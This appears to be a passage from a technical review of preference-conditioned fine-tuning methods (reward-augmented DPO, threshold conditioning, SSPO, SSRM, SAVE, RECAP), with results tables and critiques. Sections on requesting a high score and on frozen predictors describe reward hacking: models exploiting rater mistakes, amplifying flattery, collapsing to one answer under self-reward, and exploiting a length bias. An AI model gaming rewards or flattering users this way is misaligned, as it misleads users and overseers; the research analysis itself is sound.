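Tags in pretraining mark one passage at a time, so training never compares a better and a worse reply to the same prompt. Comparison datasets contain such pairs, often with the scores a language model judge gave the replies before ranking them. *Reward-Augmented Data Enhances Direct Preference Alignment of LLMs* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses these scores as conditions in DPO, which trains a chat model directly on comparisons.

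Most of the experiments use UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 scored every reply from 1 to 10. GPT-4 is therefore the frozen predictor, and every label is predicted.

### One pair becomes two

Ordinary DPO makes the preferred reply in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one, and ignores how good either is. If the scores are 9 and 8, it still pushes down the reply that scored 8, which most users would have been happy with. If the scores are 9 and 0 in one pair and 1 and 0 in another, it promotes the replies that scored 9 and 1 alike.

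Zhang and colleagues address both problems by putting a score in the prompt. Write r(x,y) for the judge's score and c for the requested one. They define a new reward that is highest when the two match:

R(x, y, c) = −(c − r(x,y))²

Suppose the judge gave two replies 9 and 6. The pair then goes into training twice, with the order reversed the second time.

| Requested score | Reward for the reply scored 9 | Reward for the reply scored 6 | Preferred reply |
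|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | −9 | The 9 |
| 6 | −9 | 0 | The 6 |

The system prompt, an instruction that comes before the conversation, contains the overall score the model should aim for. This score is 9 in the first copy and 6 in the second. It is set to 10 when people use the finished model.

The second copy trains the model to prefer the worse reply when the request is 6, and together with the first copy this forces the model to use the score. Let z be β times how much more training has raised the log-probability of the reply scored 9 than that of the reply scored 6. The DPO loss is −log σ(z) for the first copy and −log σ(−z) for the second. A model that ignored the request would have the same z in both, and its lowest possible total loss would be 2 log 2, or about 1.39, at z = 0. To do better, it has to make z positive when the request is 9 and negative when the request is 6. In SteerLM,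 ignoring the label raises the loss only slightly, because the label reveals little about the wording of the reply.

The second copy also limits how much training lowers the probability of decent replies that were rejected. Zhang and colleagues measured the log-probability of rejected test replies that had scored at least 5. Ordinary DPO lowered it substantially, while DPO with scores lowered it only slightly.

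### The UltraFeedback experiments

Zhang and colleagues trained five chat models. One of them, SPPO, is a version of Gemma 2 9B that had already been trained on UltraFeedback. The AlpacaEval figures are length-adjusted win rates in per cent.

| Model | AlpacaEval, before | AlpacaEval, DPO | AlpacaEval, DPO with scores | Arena Hard, before | Arena Hard, DPO | Arena Hard, DPO with scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
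| Mistral 7B | 19.7 | 18.8 | 26.0 | 17.0 | 17.6 | 18.3 |
| Qwen2 7B | 20.9 | 21.5 | 31.2 | 24.3 | 21.9 | 30.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.8 | 28.7 | 31.2 | 26.9 | 33.0 | 34.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 49.2 | 50.7 | 59.3 | 42.8 | 35.8 | 43.9 |
| SPPO | 55.6 | 52.8 | 61.0 | 47.6 | 40.4 | 49.0 |

Conditioning on scores improved every model on both benchmarks. Length doesn't explain the result for Qwen2, whose AlpacaEval answers were as long as those of the ordinary DPO model. SPPO's answers were 65% longer, so its result depends on how well the length adjustment works.

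These benchmarks use models such as GPT-4 as judges, and GPT-4 also supplied the training labels, so some of the gain may just be closer agreement with GPT-4's preferences. On six academic tests with fixed answers, DPO with scores beat ordinary DPO by 0.5 to 0.9 points for four of the models and scored 0.3 points lower for Mistral. These gains are much smaller, though the tests measure knowledge and reasoning more than reply quality.

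Relabelling doubles the number of pairs, so Zhang and colleagues also tried relabelling only half the prompts and dropping the rest. Qwen2 kept most of its AlpacaEval gain (29.6), but Gemma kept less than a third of its own (53.1). The wording of the prompt alone also had a small effect. Asking the ordinary DPO version of Qwen2 for a score of 10 raised its win rate from 21.5 to 24.4, although it had never trained with scores.

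The one direct comparison with SteerLM used an older 7-billion-parameter model. Its AlpacaEval win rate, without length adjustment, was 3.9% before this training, 8.2% after SteerLM, 8.6% after ordinary DPO, and 13.4% after DPO with scores. Imitating scored replies, as SteerLM does, therefore helped about as much as learning from contrasts without scores, and combining the two helped more than either alone.

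The method can also work without a separate judge. A model trained with DPO defines a reward, β log(π_DPO(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), where π_ref is the model before training. Zhang and colleagues scored UltraFeedback with this reward and trained the original Qwen2 again. The result was 32.6, slightly higher than with GPT-4's scores. This reward has an unknown offset for each prompt, which also makes Bradley–Terry scores awkward as conditions. The offset probably matters less here because each relabelled pair compares two replies to the same prompt.

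Another experiment varied the quality of the judge. Llama 3 8B wrote five replies to each prompt, and a reward model picked the best and the worst.

| Judge | Ordinary DPO | Score of the preferred reply only | Both scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| PairRM, 0.4 billion parameters | 41.8 | 44.7 | 48.2 |
| ArmoRM, 8 billion parameters | 42.3 | 48.7 | not reported |

With the weak judge, adding the reversed pair raised the result by 3.5 points. With the strong judge, using the preferred reply's score alone gave a similar result. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge more often rejects good replies, which ordinary DPO then suppresses. When both scores are used, the model learns to suppress such a reply only when a high score is requested, and still learns to write it when the requested score is lower. But if the judge ranked the two replies in the wrong order, requesting a high score still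 favours the worse one.

### Exceeding a threshold

If a preference-conditioned model learns its target exactly, it produces the replies with the requested label in the same proportions as the training data. Li, Dong and colleagues (2026) object in *Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* that the model's output is then only as good as the average of those replies. Suppose the top fifth of a dataset has scores from 0.8 to 1, with an average of 0.87. A model that imitates those replies perfectly will also average 0.87 on the training prompts, even though some of the replies score 1.

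They also bound how far an imperfect model can stray from this average. Let ε be the average KL divergence, a measure of mismatch, between the replies in the subset and the model's distribution. The model's average quality differs from the subset's by at most

(r_max − r_min) √(ε/2),

where r_max and r_min are the ends of the scale. With ε = 0.02 and a scale from 0 to 1, the difference is at most 0.1. Better training reduces ε, so it brings the model closer to the average.

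Li and colleagues therefore change the condition from "a score in this range" to "a score above this threshold". They sort the training replies into five bins by score, with the same number of replies in each, and use each reply as an example for every threshold it passes. If the thresholds were 0.6 and 0.8, a reply scoring 0.9 would appear once under each. They discard thresholds below the median, since nobody will request a poor reply. This leaves thresholds at the 60th and 80th percentiles, so the lowest-scoring 60% of replies are not used in training.

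They also write the condition as a sentence instead of a special token, for example "Generate a response with a non-toxicity score greater than 0.80", followed by an explanation of the scale. Pretraining has already taught the model something about what "greater than" and "toxicity" mean, whereas it would have to learn the meaning of a new token from scratch.

Thresholds do not remove the pull towards the average. The replies that pass the highest threshold are the ones in the top bin, so for that request the model trains on the same replies as before. Li and colleagues accept that their analysis applies to their own method at any fixed threshold. They expect their method to help on new prompts, where the model can use what it learned from the other thresholds and from the wording of the request. They acknowledge that earlier work on reinforcement learning used commands to exceed a given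 return.

They tested four versions on Qwen3 4B, a small open model. The toxicity figure is the highest score among five replies to a prompt, averaged over prompts. The code figures come from Mercury, a set of Python problems that measures whether a program works and how fast it runs compared with reference solutions. NDCG@10 measures how close the right recommendations are to the top of a ten-item list, with a maximum of 1.

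| Condition | Toxicity (lower is better) | Programs that work | Code efficiency | Recommendation, NDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range, as a token | 0.134 | 71.8% | 0.650 | 0.0072 |
| Range, in words | 0.129 | 73.1% | 0.662 | 0.0074 |
| Threshold, as a token | 0.125 | 76.4% | 0.676 | 0.0107 |
| Threshold, in words | 0.115 | 77.7% | 0.714 | 0.0115 |

For comparison, unconditional fine-tuning on the best quarter of the replies gave a toxicity of 0.139, 72.3% working programs and an efficiency of 0.563. DPO did worse on code than this fine-tuning did.

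The three tasks use different kinds of labels. The recommendation experiment uses ratings that Amazon customers gave to CDs and records, and its score rose by 60%, though from a very low base. Code efficiency is measured by running the program, so a program cannot raise its score just by looking efficient. In the breakdown by difficulty, however, the best model's efficiency score on easy problems was 0.956 although only 84.5% of its programs worked, which should be impossible if failed programs score zero. The overall figures do not have this inconsistency.

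Repeating the better replies does not explain the gain, because efficiency reached only 0.598 when Li and colleagues repeated replies in the same way but left out the conditions. The choice of thresholds mattered a great deal, though, since keeping the low ones raised toxicity to 0.173 for the token version, worse than unconditional fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues found a milder effect when they removed the training pairs that requested a low-scoring rejected reply, which raised Qwen2's win rate from 31.2 to 31.8. Removing the pairs that requested a high-scoring rejected reply lowered it to 29.4. If nobody will request bad replies, it seems better not to train the model much on producing them.

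Li and colleagues use feedback already in the data and don't train a reward predictor. Thresholds could also make predicted labels more robust, because a predictor that confuses a 7 with a 9 still gets "at least 5" right. But this doesn't help at the highest threshold, where the predictor has to separate very good replies from the best.

### Requesting a high score instead of maximising it

Both groups request the best replies they can get, but there is a safety argument for requesting a slightly lower score. RLHF pushes a model towards the highest available score, even when reaching it means exploiting the raters' mistakes. If one instead requests a high score that people's replies regularly reach, the model imitates those replies, most of which probably didn't earn their scores by exploiting such mistakes.

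The argument depends on what conditioning trains a model to do. *Safety considerations for online generative modeling* explains this with the decision transformer, an earlier model that learns to play a video game by predicting sequences of game states, rewards and actions. Without a condition, it would imitate typical human play. Conditioned on a reward, it imitates past games that earned that reward, rather than searching for the moves that make the reward most likely.

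Conditioning in this way resembles quantilization, a proposal for limiting how hard a system optimises. A quantilizer ranks a reference set of options by estimated score and picks at random from the top share, such as the top 10%, instead of taking the highest-scoring option. The formula for the conditional target gives a similar limit:

p(y|x,c) = p(y|x) q(c|x,y) / q(c|x) ≤ p(y|x) / q(c|x),

because q(c|x,y) cannot exceed 1. If a tenth of the existing replies to a prompt have the requested label, no kind of reply can become more than ten times as common as it was.

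Suppose one reply in a million is a ramble to which the predictor gives a reward of 6, while every other reply gets 1. Conditioning on a label that a tenth of replies have produces the ramble at most once in 100,000 replies. In RLHF, the ideal solution multiplies each reply's original probability by e^(r/β) and rescales, where r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty for departing from the original model. With a weak penalty, β = 0.25, the ramble makes up 99.8% of the output. With β = 1, it makes up about one reply in 6,700, so a stronger penalty gives RLHF much of the same protection.

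The limit restricts how far the output can move from the data, but it does nothing about mistakes that are already common in the predicted labels. If flattering wrong replies make up 2% of the data and the predictor puts all of them in its top tenth, they will make up 20% of what the model writes when someone requests the top label. This is a tenfold increase, which the limit allows.

Conditioning can preserve errors that maximising would remove. In the business-plan example, the conditioned model flatters in 38.5% of its "good" replies. A model that maximised the predicted chance of being good would never flatter, because the predictor still ranks helpful replies first. If the predictor instead gave flattery a 90% chance of being good and helpful replies 80%, the maximiser would always flatter and the conditioned model would flatter 53% of the time. Compared with maximising, conditioning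 therefore produces fewer bad replies when the predictor's ranking is wrong and more when it is right.

The protection also varies by prompt. A score that a tenth of all replies reach may be reached by only one in a thousand replies to a hard legal question, which raises the limit from tenfold to a thousandfold. The limit also assumes that the model has learned its target exactly, which is least likely for a label with few examples.

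### What moderation costs

Even people who favour conditioning on these grounds concede that it tends to perform worse. The model has to learn the whole range of replies at each score, which is harder than finding one kind of reply that scores well. They also accept that the model still exploits raters to some extent, and more so as the requested score becomes more extreme. But its output stays varied, which helps someone who wants several drafts to choose from.

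Li and colleagues' results suggest that the fixed dataset causes much of the gap. They compared their best version with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and with Quark, an older method that also conditions on score ranges but keeps generating and scoring new replies.

| Method | Toxicity | Programs that work | Code efficiency | Training time, toxicity / code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
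| Threshold in words, fixed data | 0.115 | 77.7% | 0.714 | 8.1 / 12.4 hours |
| Quark, new data | 0.107 | 81.3% | 0.730 | 11.1 / 20.8 hours |
| PPO, new data | 0.102 | 82.6% | 0.719 | 12.9 / 24.5 hours |

Quark came close to PPO although it conditions on a score, so conditioning need not hurt performance much. One could use new data to raise the requested score gradually, each time requesting only a score that the model's recent replies often reach. But each round multiplies the limit on how much more common a kind of reply can become, so two rounds that each request the top tenth can make it up to a hundred times as common as in the original data. With each round, the predictor also has to score replies that are less like the ones it learned from.

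### Which score to request

When Zhang and colleagues' version of Qwen2 was asked for replies scoring 6, 8 and 10, its AlpacaEval win rates were 25.6, 28.7 and 31.2. Requesting the top score therefore worked best, even though preference data contain few of the highest-scoring replies. But even a request for 6 beat the ordinary DPO model's 21.5, so the requested score controls relative quality more than it predicts the score a reply will get. The theorem that accompanies the method doesn't determine how high a score to request. Its error bound shrinks as N^(−1/2), where N is the number of preference pairs, but grows when the data cover the best replies poorly. The bound also assumes that the preferences in the data come from the true reward.

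Li and colleagues tried requests higher than any in training by multiplying the highest threshold by factors from 1.04 to 1.24. For a threshold of 0.80, the smallest factor gives a request of 0.83. Performance improved slightly at first and then declined, much as it did in Yuan and colleagues' synthetic experiment. The larger factors may produce requests that don't make sense. Li and colleagues give 0.82 as an example of a code threshold, and multiplying it by 1.24 gives 1.02, which is above the scale's maximum of 1.

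The number of levels also matters. Replacing the five ranges with exact scores to two decimal places cut the share of working programs from 73.1% to 63.0%, presumably because few examples share any one score. Zhang and colleagues saw a slight improvement when they stretched their scale from 1–10 to 1–100. This doesn't contradict the result on code, because stretching a scale creates no new levels.

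A reasonable first choice is the highest level with plenty of examples for the kinds of prompt the model will receive. Developers can then generate replies at that level and the levels on either side, and have people rate them without knowing which level was requested for each reply. The predictor's own scores are not enough for this check, because they may keep rising with the requested level after the human ratings have levelled off. The requested level should go no higher than the point where the human ratings stop improving.

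## Semi-supervised preference optimisation, where the predictor keeps learning

*Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025), accepted for the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, describes SSPO, which trains a chat model on a few pairs of replies with a known better reply and many single replies that have no rating. The chat model itself scores the unrated replies. Training makes replies labelled winning more likely and replies labelled losing less likely. The model takes no preference label as input, so a user cannot ask it for a reply of quality 3 or 9. The scorer is therefore free to change during training, whereas a requested score is only useful if it keeps the same meaning throughout.

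### How the model labels unrated replies

The reward comes from SimPO, a variant of DPO:

r_θ(x,y) = (β/|y|) log π_θ(y|x)

Here π_θ is the chat model in training, |y| is the number of tokens in the reply, and β is 10. The reward is therefore ten times the average log-probability of a token, and every update to the model changes it. Fu and colleagues' self-rewarding model used nearly the same quantity, but SSPO also has labelled pairs to correct it. On these pairs, the loss is

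−log σ(r_θ(x,y⁺) − r_θ(x,y⁻) − Δ),

where Δ = 2 is the margin by which the winning reply should lead.

An unrated reply has no partner, so SSPO compares its reward with a threshold δ. To set the threshold, it collects the rewards of the winning and losing replies in the labelled pairs and smooths each set into a curve (kernel density estimation). It then picks the δ with the lowest estimated error rate:

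R(δ) = P(win) · P(r < δ | winning) + P(lose) · P(r > δ | losing)

P(win) is the assumed share of winning replies among the unrated ones, which Lee and colleagues set to 0.5.

Suppose the rewards of winning and losing replies are normally distributed with means of −8 and −10, each with a standard deviation of 1. The best threshold is −9, which puts 16% of each group on the wrong side. An unrated reply with a reward of −8.7 gets the label "winning", and one with −9.3 gets the label "losing".

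SSPO estimates a threshold from each batch and moves its running threshold 5% of the way towards that estimate. It also standardises the rewards, because their scale shifts during training. With P(win) = 0.5, the loss on an unrated reply is −½ log σ(r − δ) if its label is "winning" and −½ log σ(δ − r) if its label is "losing".

This loss gives the least certain labels the most influence. A reply 0.1 above the threshold gets ten times the weight in the model's update as a reply 3 above it. Lee and colleagues' gradient formula contradicts their statement that replies far above the threshold get strong reinforcement.

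Offsets between prompts also make a single threshold for all prompts unreliable, since a good answer to an unusual question can easily have a lower average log-probability than a poor answer to a routine one.

### Moving weight to the predicted labels

The full loss is γ times the loss on the pairs plus 1 − γ times the loss on the unrated replies, with

γ = max(γ_min, e^(−λt)),

where t is the training step. As with the digit classifier described earlier, the predicted labels start with almost no weight because early guesses are poor, and they count for more as γ falls from 1. The minimum, γ_min, is the pairs' share of the data, which is 2.9% with 611 pairs and 20,786 unrated replies.

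The weight may never get near that minimum. With the decay rate for Mistral 7B in this setting, γ takes 693 steps to halve, while two passes over the data in batches of 64 take about 670. If a step means one batch, the pairs still had about half the weight when training ended. In Lee and colleagues' plot, the unrated replies contribute most of the loss by then, but that could also be because the loss on the pairs has fallen further.

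### What the theorem guarantees

Theorem 1 concerns a threshold that separates winning from losing replies perfectly. It treats the rewards of the n winning replies as independent draws from one distribution, with mean μ_w, and those of the n losing replies as independent draws from another, with a lower mean μ_l. Both distributions must be sub-Gaussian, meaning that extreme values are at least as rare as under a normal distribution with variance σ_w² or σ_l². For a failure probability α, choose t₁ and t₂ so that

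n · [exp(−t₁²/2σ_l²) + exp(−t₂²/2σ_w²)] ≤ α.

If a threshold lies between μ_l + t₁ and μ_w − t₂, then with probability at least 1 − α, every losing reply in the labelled set has a reward below the threshold and every winning reply has a reward above it.

For such a threshold to fit, the means must be much further apart than the two standard deviations in the example above. With equal spreads and α = 0.05, they must differ by nine standard deviations for 611 pairs and ten for 6,113. The required gap grows with the number of pairs because a single overlapping reply is enough to break the separation.

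"With high probability" refers to the draw of the labelled pairs, and the guarantee covers only those pairs, not the unrated replies, which in the main experiments come from a different dataset. The rewards are not really independent, since the model has trained on the same pairs. Lee and colleagues call the theorem a conceptual foundation for the stage when the model already separates the two groups well. The practical threshold doesn't depend on the theorem, because one can minimise the estimated error rate even when the groups overlap.

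### The SSPO experiments

Lee and colleagues took 1% or 10% of the pairs in UltraFeedback (611 or 6,113) and added 20,786 single replies from UltraChat, a dataset for ordinary fine-tuning. The baselines include DPO, its variants SimPO and ORPO, and KTO, which can learn from single replies marked good or bad. SPA generates new pairs and labels them with the model's own reward, and Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling (SSRM) retrains a separate predictor. The figures are length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rates in per cent, judged by GPT-4 Turbo.

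| Method | Mistral 7B, 1% of pairs | Mistral 7B, 10% | Llama 3 8B, 1% of pairs | Llama 3 8B, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 17.0 | 18.0 | 12.1 | 13.0 |
| SimPO | 13.2 | 18.1 | 14.3 | 13.0 |
| ORPO | 15.0 | 16.7 | 9.4 | 10.0 |
| KTO | 16.4 | 18.8 | 14.4 | 16.7 |
| SSRM | 14.9 | 16.2 | 14.9 | 15.1 |
| SPA | 18.2 | 19.1 | 13.4 | 14.5 |
| SSPO | 26.7 | 30.0 | 14.8 | 20.7 |

With Mistral, SSPO did better using 1% of the pairs than any of these baselines did using 10%. With Llama and 1% of the pairs, it had no real advantage over SSRM. On MT-Bench, Mistral scored 7.7 with SSPO and 7.6 with DPO.

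Most of the Mistral gain can be achieved without predicted labels. In an appendix, Lee and colleagues combine DPO on the pairs with ordinary fine-tuning on the UltraChat replies, which treats every unrated reply as good. With 1% of the pairs, adding the fine-tuning raised DPO's score from 17.0 to 26.5, compared with 26.7 for SSPO. With 10%, the combination scored 29.5, compared with 30.0 for SSPO. A similar combination with SimPO, whose reward SSPO shares, scored 25.1 and 27.3, so the predicted labels may add one to three points over that method.

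The baselines that used only the pairs also had little chance to learn, because one pass over 611 pairs in batches of 64 gives only about ten updates. DPO used a twentieth of SSPO's learning rate for these updates, although Lee and colleagues did search over learning rates.

The schedule for γ made a small difference. With Mistral and 10% of the pairs, the result was 30.0 with the schedule, 29.3 with γ held at 0.5, and 27.5 with γ held at 0.1. The assumed share of winning replies mattered more, since setting it to 0.1 or 0.9 lowered the result to about 25.6. Lee and colleagues describe this as robust because it still beats the baselines in their main table. But it is four points below the result from treating every unrated reply as good, so predicted labels did worse than no predicted labels when the assumed share was badly wrong. They report no ablation with a fixed threshold or a frozen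 reward.

The argument for SSPO is that human comparisons are expensive, and Lee and colleagues put the cost at $10 to $30 each. However, GPT-4 labelled the UltraFeedback pairs, so the main experiments don't test whether a few hundred human comparisons would be enough.

A small synthetic test did have clean labels. Each prompt was a list of ten random words, with the shortest word as the winner and the longest as the loser. With ten labelled pairs and 1,000 unrated samples, SSPO picked the winner 84% of the time, against 76% for the best baseline. With 1,000 pairs, the advantage was gone. Lee and colleagues also swapped half the labels and still got 76% accuracy with ten pairs, which they count as robustness to noise. But labels that are half wrong contain no information about which word should win, so this accuracy must come from something else. Accuracy also fell to 56% with 100 pairs.

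### Retraining a separate predictor

*Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training* (SSRM; He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) keeps the predictor separate from the chat model, and only the predictor learns from its own labels. The predictor is a language model that reads a prompt and two replies and gives the probability that each reply is the better one.

1. Train the predictor on the labelled pairs.
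2. Run it over the unlabelled pairs and mark the reply it rates higher as the winner.
3. Keep only the pairs on which its probability is at least 0.8.
4. Add these to the human-labelled pairs and train again.
5. Repeat from step 2 with the new predictor.

In the experiments, each round of training starts from the original language model rather than from the previous predictor, so earlier mistakes can carry over only through the labels.

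He and colleagues took 700,000 comparisons and hid most of the labels. The table gives average accuracy on RewardBench.

| Predictor | Labelled share | Before self-training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 1/4 | 52.4% | 55.3% | 62.2% | 62.5% | 65.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 1/16 | 68.8% | 79.0% | 82.8% | 84.2% | 86.2% |

For Llama, three rounds had about the same effect as roughly 130,000 labels, because ordinary training on a quarter of the labels gave 83.7%. This is much better evidence for predicted labels than SSPO provides. The method also improved a chat model trained on the predictor's labels, from 1.76 to 2.29 on MT-Bench, though both scores are very low on a ten-point scale.

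These gains seem to conflict with the earlier causal argument that a reward predictor can learn little from unlabelled replies. Plausibly, Llama had already learned a good deal about correct and harmful answers in its earlier training, and further training on the cases it predicted confidently helped it apply this knowledge when comparing replies. If so, self-training would help less with preferences that the language model has never learned.

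### Confidence and self-confirmation

He and colleagues use the 0.8 threshold for two reasons. A model that retrains on all its own labels learns nothing new, since it already predicts them, so the threshold selects a subset. They also want that subset to be more accurate than the rest. If the predictor's probabilities are right, at most one in five of the selected labels will be wrong, and usually fewer.

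The threshold therefore depends on calibration, which He and colleagues checked against the hidden labels. After its first training, Gemma was underconfident, especially for probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8, and most of its probabilities for the correct reply were near 0.5. After three rounds, its probabilities matched its accuracy more closely, especially at the high end, and it gave the correct reply a higher probability overall. The closer match is good evidence that Gemma did not simply become overconfident.

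A predictor can be calibrated across a whole dataset and still be consistently wrong about one kind of pair. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.85 that people prefer a flattering reply to a helpful one, when most people prefer the helpful one. These pairs pass the threshold, and the next predictor trains on them as though people had chosen flattery every time. A higher threshold would exclude them only if it exceeded 0.85, and after another round the predictor might give 0.95.

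One of He and colleagues' results looks a lot like this. They trained PairRM, a small existing reward model, further on its own labels alone. Its accuracy rose from 39.8% to 88.9% on safety pairs but fell from 53.3% to 43.0% on hard chat pairs, which is worse than guessing. Its average still rose by 12 points, so the average alone doesn't reveal the drop. They link the weakness on hard pairs to length, because ordinary chat pairs tend to favour long replies and the hard ones short replies.

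He and colleagues acknowledge that a poor first predictor can spread its errors through later rounds, though they think the threshold largely prevents this. *ConsistRM* (2026) instead combines the predictor's current label with the average of its earlier labels for the same example. This dampens labels that flip from round to round, but a mistake that the predictor makes every time would remain.

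SSPO is more exposed to self-confirmation, because raising a reply's probability also raises its reward. Once an unrated reply is labelled "winning", training pushes its reward further above the threshold, unless the threshold rises as well. Lee and colleagues argue that the labelled pairs and the moving threshold protect against this, and they plot the rewards of winning and losing replies separating during training. But the rewards would also separate if the model were confirming its own mistakes. Comparing a sample of SSPO's labels with human ratings would be a better test.

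### Do learning predictors beat frozen ones?

No experiment here compares a frozen predictor with a learning one for training a preference-conditioned model, and the SSPO paper doesn't make that comparison for its own method. The closest test on preferences uses reinforcement learning. In *The Flip Side of RLHF*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a chat model against a reward model that either stays fixed or learns from its own scores of the chat model's latest replies. Their method, SAVE, estimates the average reward for each prompt, treats replies that score above it as good and those below it as bad, and discards replies that score too close to it. Unlike in SSPO, each prompt therefore has its own threshold.

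With Qwen3 4B as the chat model, the length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rate was 51.7% with a fixed reward model and 53.3% with one that kept learning. Wang and colleagues then used the improved reward model to train a fresh chat model, which had the highest win rate, 54.2%. With a weaker chat model, the three figures were 16.3%, 17.9% and 20.2%.

The reward model's average accuracy over six benchmarks rose only slightly, from 76.0% to 77.3%. Replacing the learned estimate of each prompt's average reward with the plain average of the sampled replies lowered accuracy to 68.6%, so a small change in how a predictor labels its own data can hurt accuracy far more than freezing the predictor. All the judges in these tests were automatic.

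Results on mathematics are mixed on whether the source of the labels should stay fixed. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, reward a model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. On one dataset, accuracy rose for 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed while the reward jumped, because the model had learned to give nearly the same final answer to every problem. Labels from a fixed earlier checkpoint kept training stable. In *Co-rewarding* (2025), however, a model hardly improved when its teacher never changed, but kept improving when the teacher was slowly updated to match it.

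A frozen scorer can also be exploited even if it stays accurate. In *Unlocking the Critic* (2026), the reward comes from a frozen model that predicts whether an answer will be correct. Its ability to rank answers did not change significantly over 310 steps of training. But the gains from using its raw score as the reward declined later in training, as the model being trained exploited the score's remaining length bias.

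In all these experiments except SSRM and SSPO, the model generates new replies during training, so a predictor that is still learning has new data to adapt to. For a fixed dataset, the results from SSRM and SAVE suggest training the predictor beforehand, then freezing it and labelling the data once.

Freezing also makes the labels easier to check. About 400 human ratings of randomly chosen examples are enough to estimate a frozen predictor's error rate to within five percentage points, and the estimate holds for the whole training run. In SSRM, one can reuse the same ratings to check every round, provided the predictor never trains on them. In SSPO, a reply labelled "losing" at step 100 may be "winning" at step 500, so one would have to repeat the check throughout training and record which labels the model had learned from.

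## A robot policy whose predictor is retrained between rounds

A predictor can also stay frozen while the conditioned model trains and then learn from new data before the next round. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes RECAP, a method of this kind from the robotics company Physical Intelligence. The model, also called π\*0.6, is a vision-language-action model that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs short sequences of motor commands, called action chunks.

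The predictor here is a value function that estimates how far the robot is from finishing its task, rather than which movements people prefer. The training problem is the same because the model needs a label for every action chunk, but people only label each whole attempt as a success or failure. In the notation used so far, x is the images and instruction, y is the action chunk, and c is "yes" if the chunk went better than expected and "no" otherwise.

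### From one verdict to thousands of labels

The robot receives a reward of −1 at every time step and a large extra penalty at the end of a failed attempt. At any moment in a successful attempt, the remaining reward is therefore minus the number of steps left. The value function V(x) learns to predict the remaining reward from the images and the instruction. At 50 commands per second, a 200-second attempt has 10,000 steps, so one success-or-failure label and the step count provide 10,000 training targets.

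V rates situations, not movements. To rate a movement, RECAP computes its advantage, which is how much better the next 50 steps went than V predicted:

A = (reward over the next 50 steps) + V(x after 50 steps) − V(x now)

Suppose a robot is making espresso and V predicts that it needs another 1,000 steps.

| What the robot does in the next 50 steps | Predicted steps left afterwards | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
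| Works at the expected pace | 950 | −50 − 950 + 1,000 = 0 |
| Picks up the coffee holder cleanly | 900 | −50 − 900 + 1,000 = +50 |
| Grips the coffee holder at a bad angle | 1,200 | −50 − 1,200 + 1,000 = −250 |

A robot may grip a holder badly and have trouble only later, when the holder won't fit into the machine. Physical Intelligence's announcement *π\*0.6* (2025) uses this example to explain why judging only the whole attempt is not enough. A value function that has learned how such grips usually end can penalise the grip itself.

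Subtracting V(x now) also removes the offset between situations that made Bradley–Terry scores awkward to condition on. A crumpled shirt takes longer to fold than a flat one, but a good movement can have a positive advantage with either. "Yes" therefore means better than usual from this point, even if the usual result is poor.

The label is "yes" if the advantage exceeds a threshold. Amin and colleagues generally set the threshold so that about 40% of the robot's own data passed. For T-shirts and shorts, where training on demonstrations had produced a reliable but slow robot, they let only about 10% pass. A stricter threshold lets the robot depart further from its past behaviour. By the limit given earlier for conditioning, a movement can become up to 10 times as common when 10% of the data passes, compared with 2.5 times when 40% passes.

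The policy (the model that controls the robot) then trains on all the data, good and bad, with the text "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" placed before the actions. This text is left blank in a random 30% of examples. When the trained policy runs the robot, the text is always "Advantage: positive", and the value function is no longer needed.

### Demonstrations and expert corrections

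Before this, the model trains on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations in which nobody has rated the individual movements. The value function learns from them how long each task usually takes, then labels the same demonstrations. It tends to label a fumbled grasp "no" and a quick one "yes". At this stage, the advantage compares V with the time the demonstration took to finish. This is noisier than looking 50 steps ahead, but it needs only one prediction per example.

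The next stage uses demonstrations of a single task, and every movement is labeled "yes", whatever the value function predicts. Amin and colleagues found that this worked slightly better. This stage amounts to ordinary supervised fine-tuning, and it produces the first policy that attempts the task on its own.

While the robot works, an expert may take over by remote control to correct a mistake. RECAP labels all of these corrections "yes" too, though the value function might give some of them a negative advantage. Suppose the expert spends 50 steps putting down the badly gripped coffee holder, and V still predicts 1,200 steps left. The advantage is then −50, although letting go was the right thing to do. A value function trained on few recoveries has too little data to predict that this one will help.

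SteerLM did the opposite and overwrote human ratings with predicted ones. Both choices make some sense, because SteerLM's human labels were noisy crowd ratings, whereas a correction shows the robot how to get out of a situation it got into. But labelling corrections "yes" also gives that label to an expert's hesitation or clumsy takeover. In the version of the paper for the 2026 conference Robotics: Science and Systems, Amin and colleagues acknowledge that operators cannot guarantee the best behaviour and that taking over can disrupt the task. They collected no corrections for T-shirts and shorts, because the robot was approaching the operators' speed and had become hard to correct.

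### What changes between rounds

After training, the robots make new attempts and people record which ones succeed. The value function is then retrained on all the data collected for the task, and the policy is retrained with the updated labels. Both restart from their pretrained versions rather than from the previous round. Amin and colleagues found this useful for avoiding drift over several rounds. A round of training took about 200 hours on a single H100 chip on average.

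A robot needs new data more than a chat model trained on existing replies does, because the policy's outputs y affect its later inputs x. A small mistake puts the robot in a situation slightly unlike its training data, where a larger mistake is more likely. A value function trained only on smooth demonstrations has little basis for judging such situations, for example what happens after the robot drops a cup.

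Retraining also raises the standard for a "yes". Suppose a movement puts the robot on course to finish in 900 steps. If V predicts 1,000, the advantage is +100. If V is retrained after the robot improves and now predicts 800, the same movement has an advantage of −100. Adjusting the threshold could partly make up for an outdated value function, but it wouldn't correct its ranking of movements in unfamiliar situations.

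### The Physical Intelligence experiments

| Task | Time limit | New attempts collected |
|---|---|---|
| Fold a T-shirt or shorts | 200 seconds | 300 per round, without corrections |
| Fold varied laundry, tested on button-up shirts | 500 seconds | 450 autonomous, 287 with corrections |
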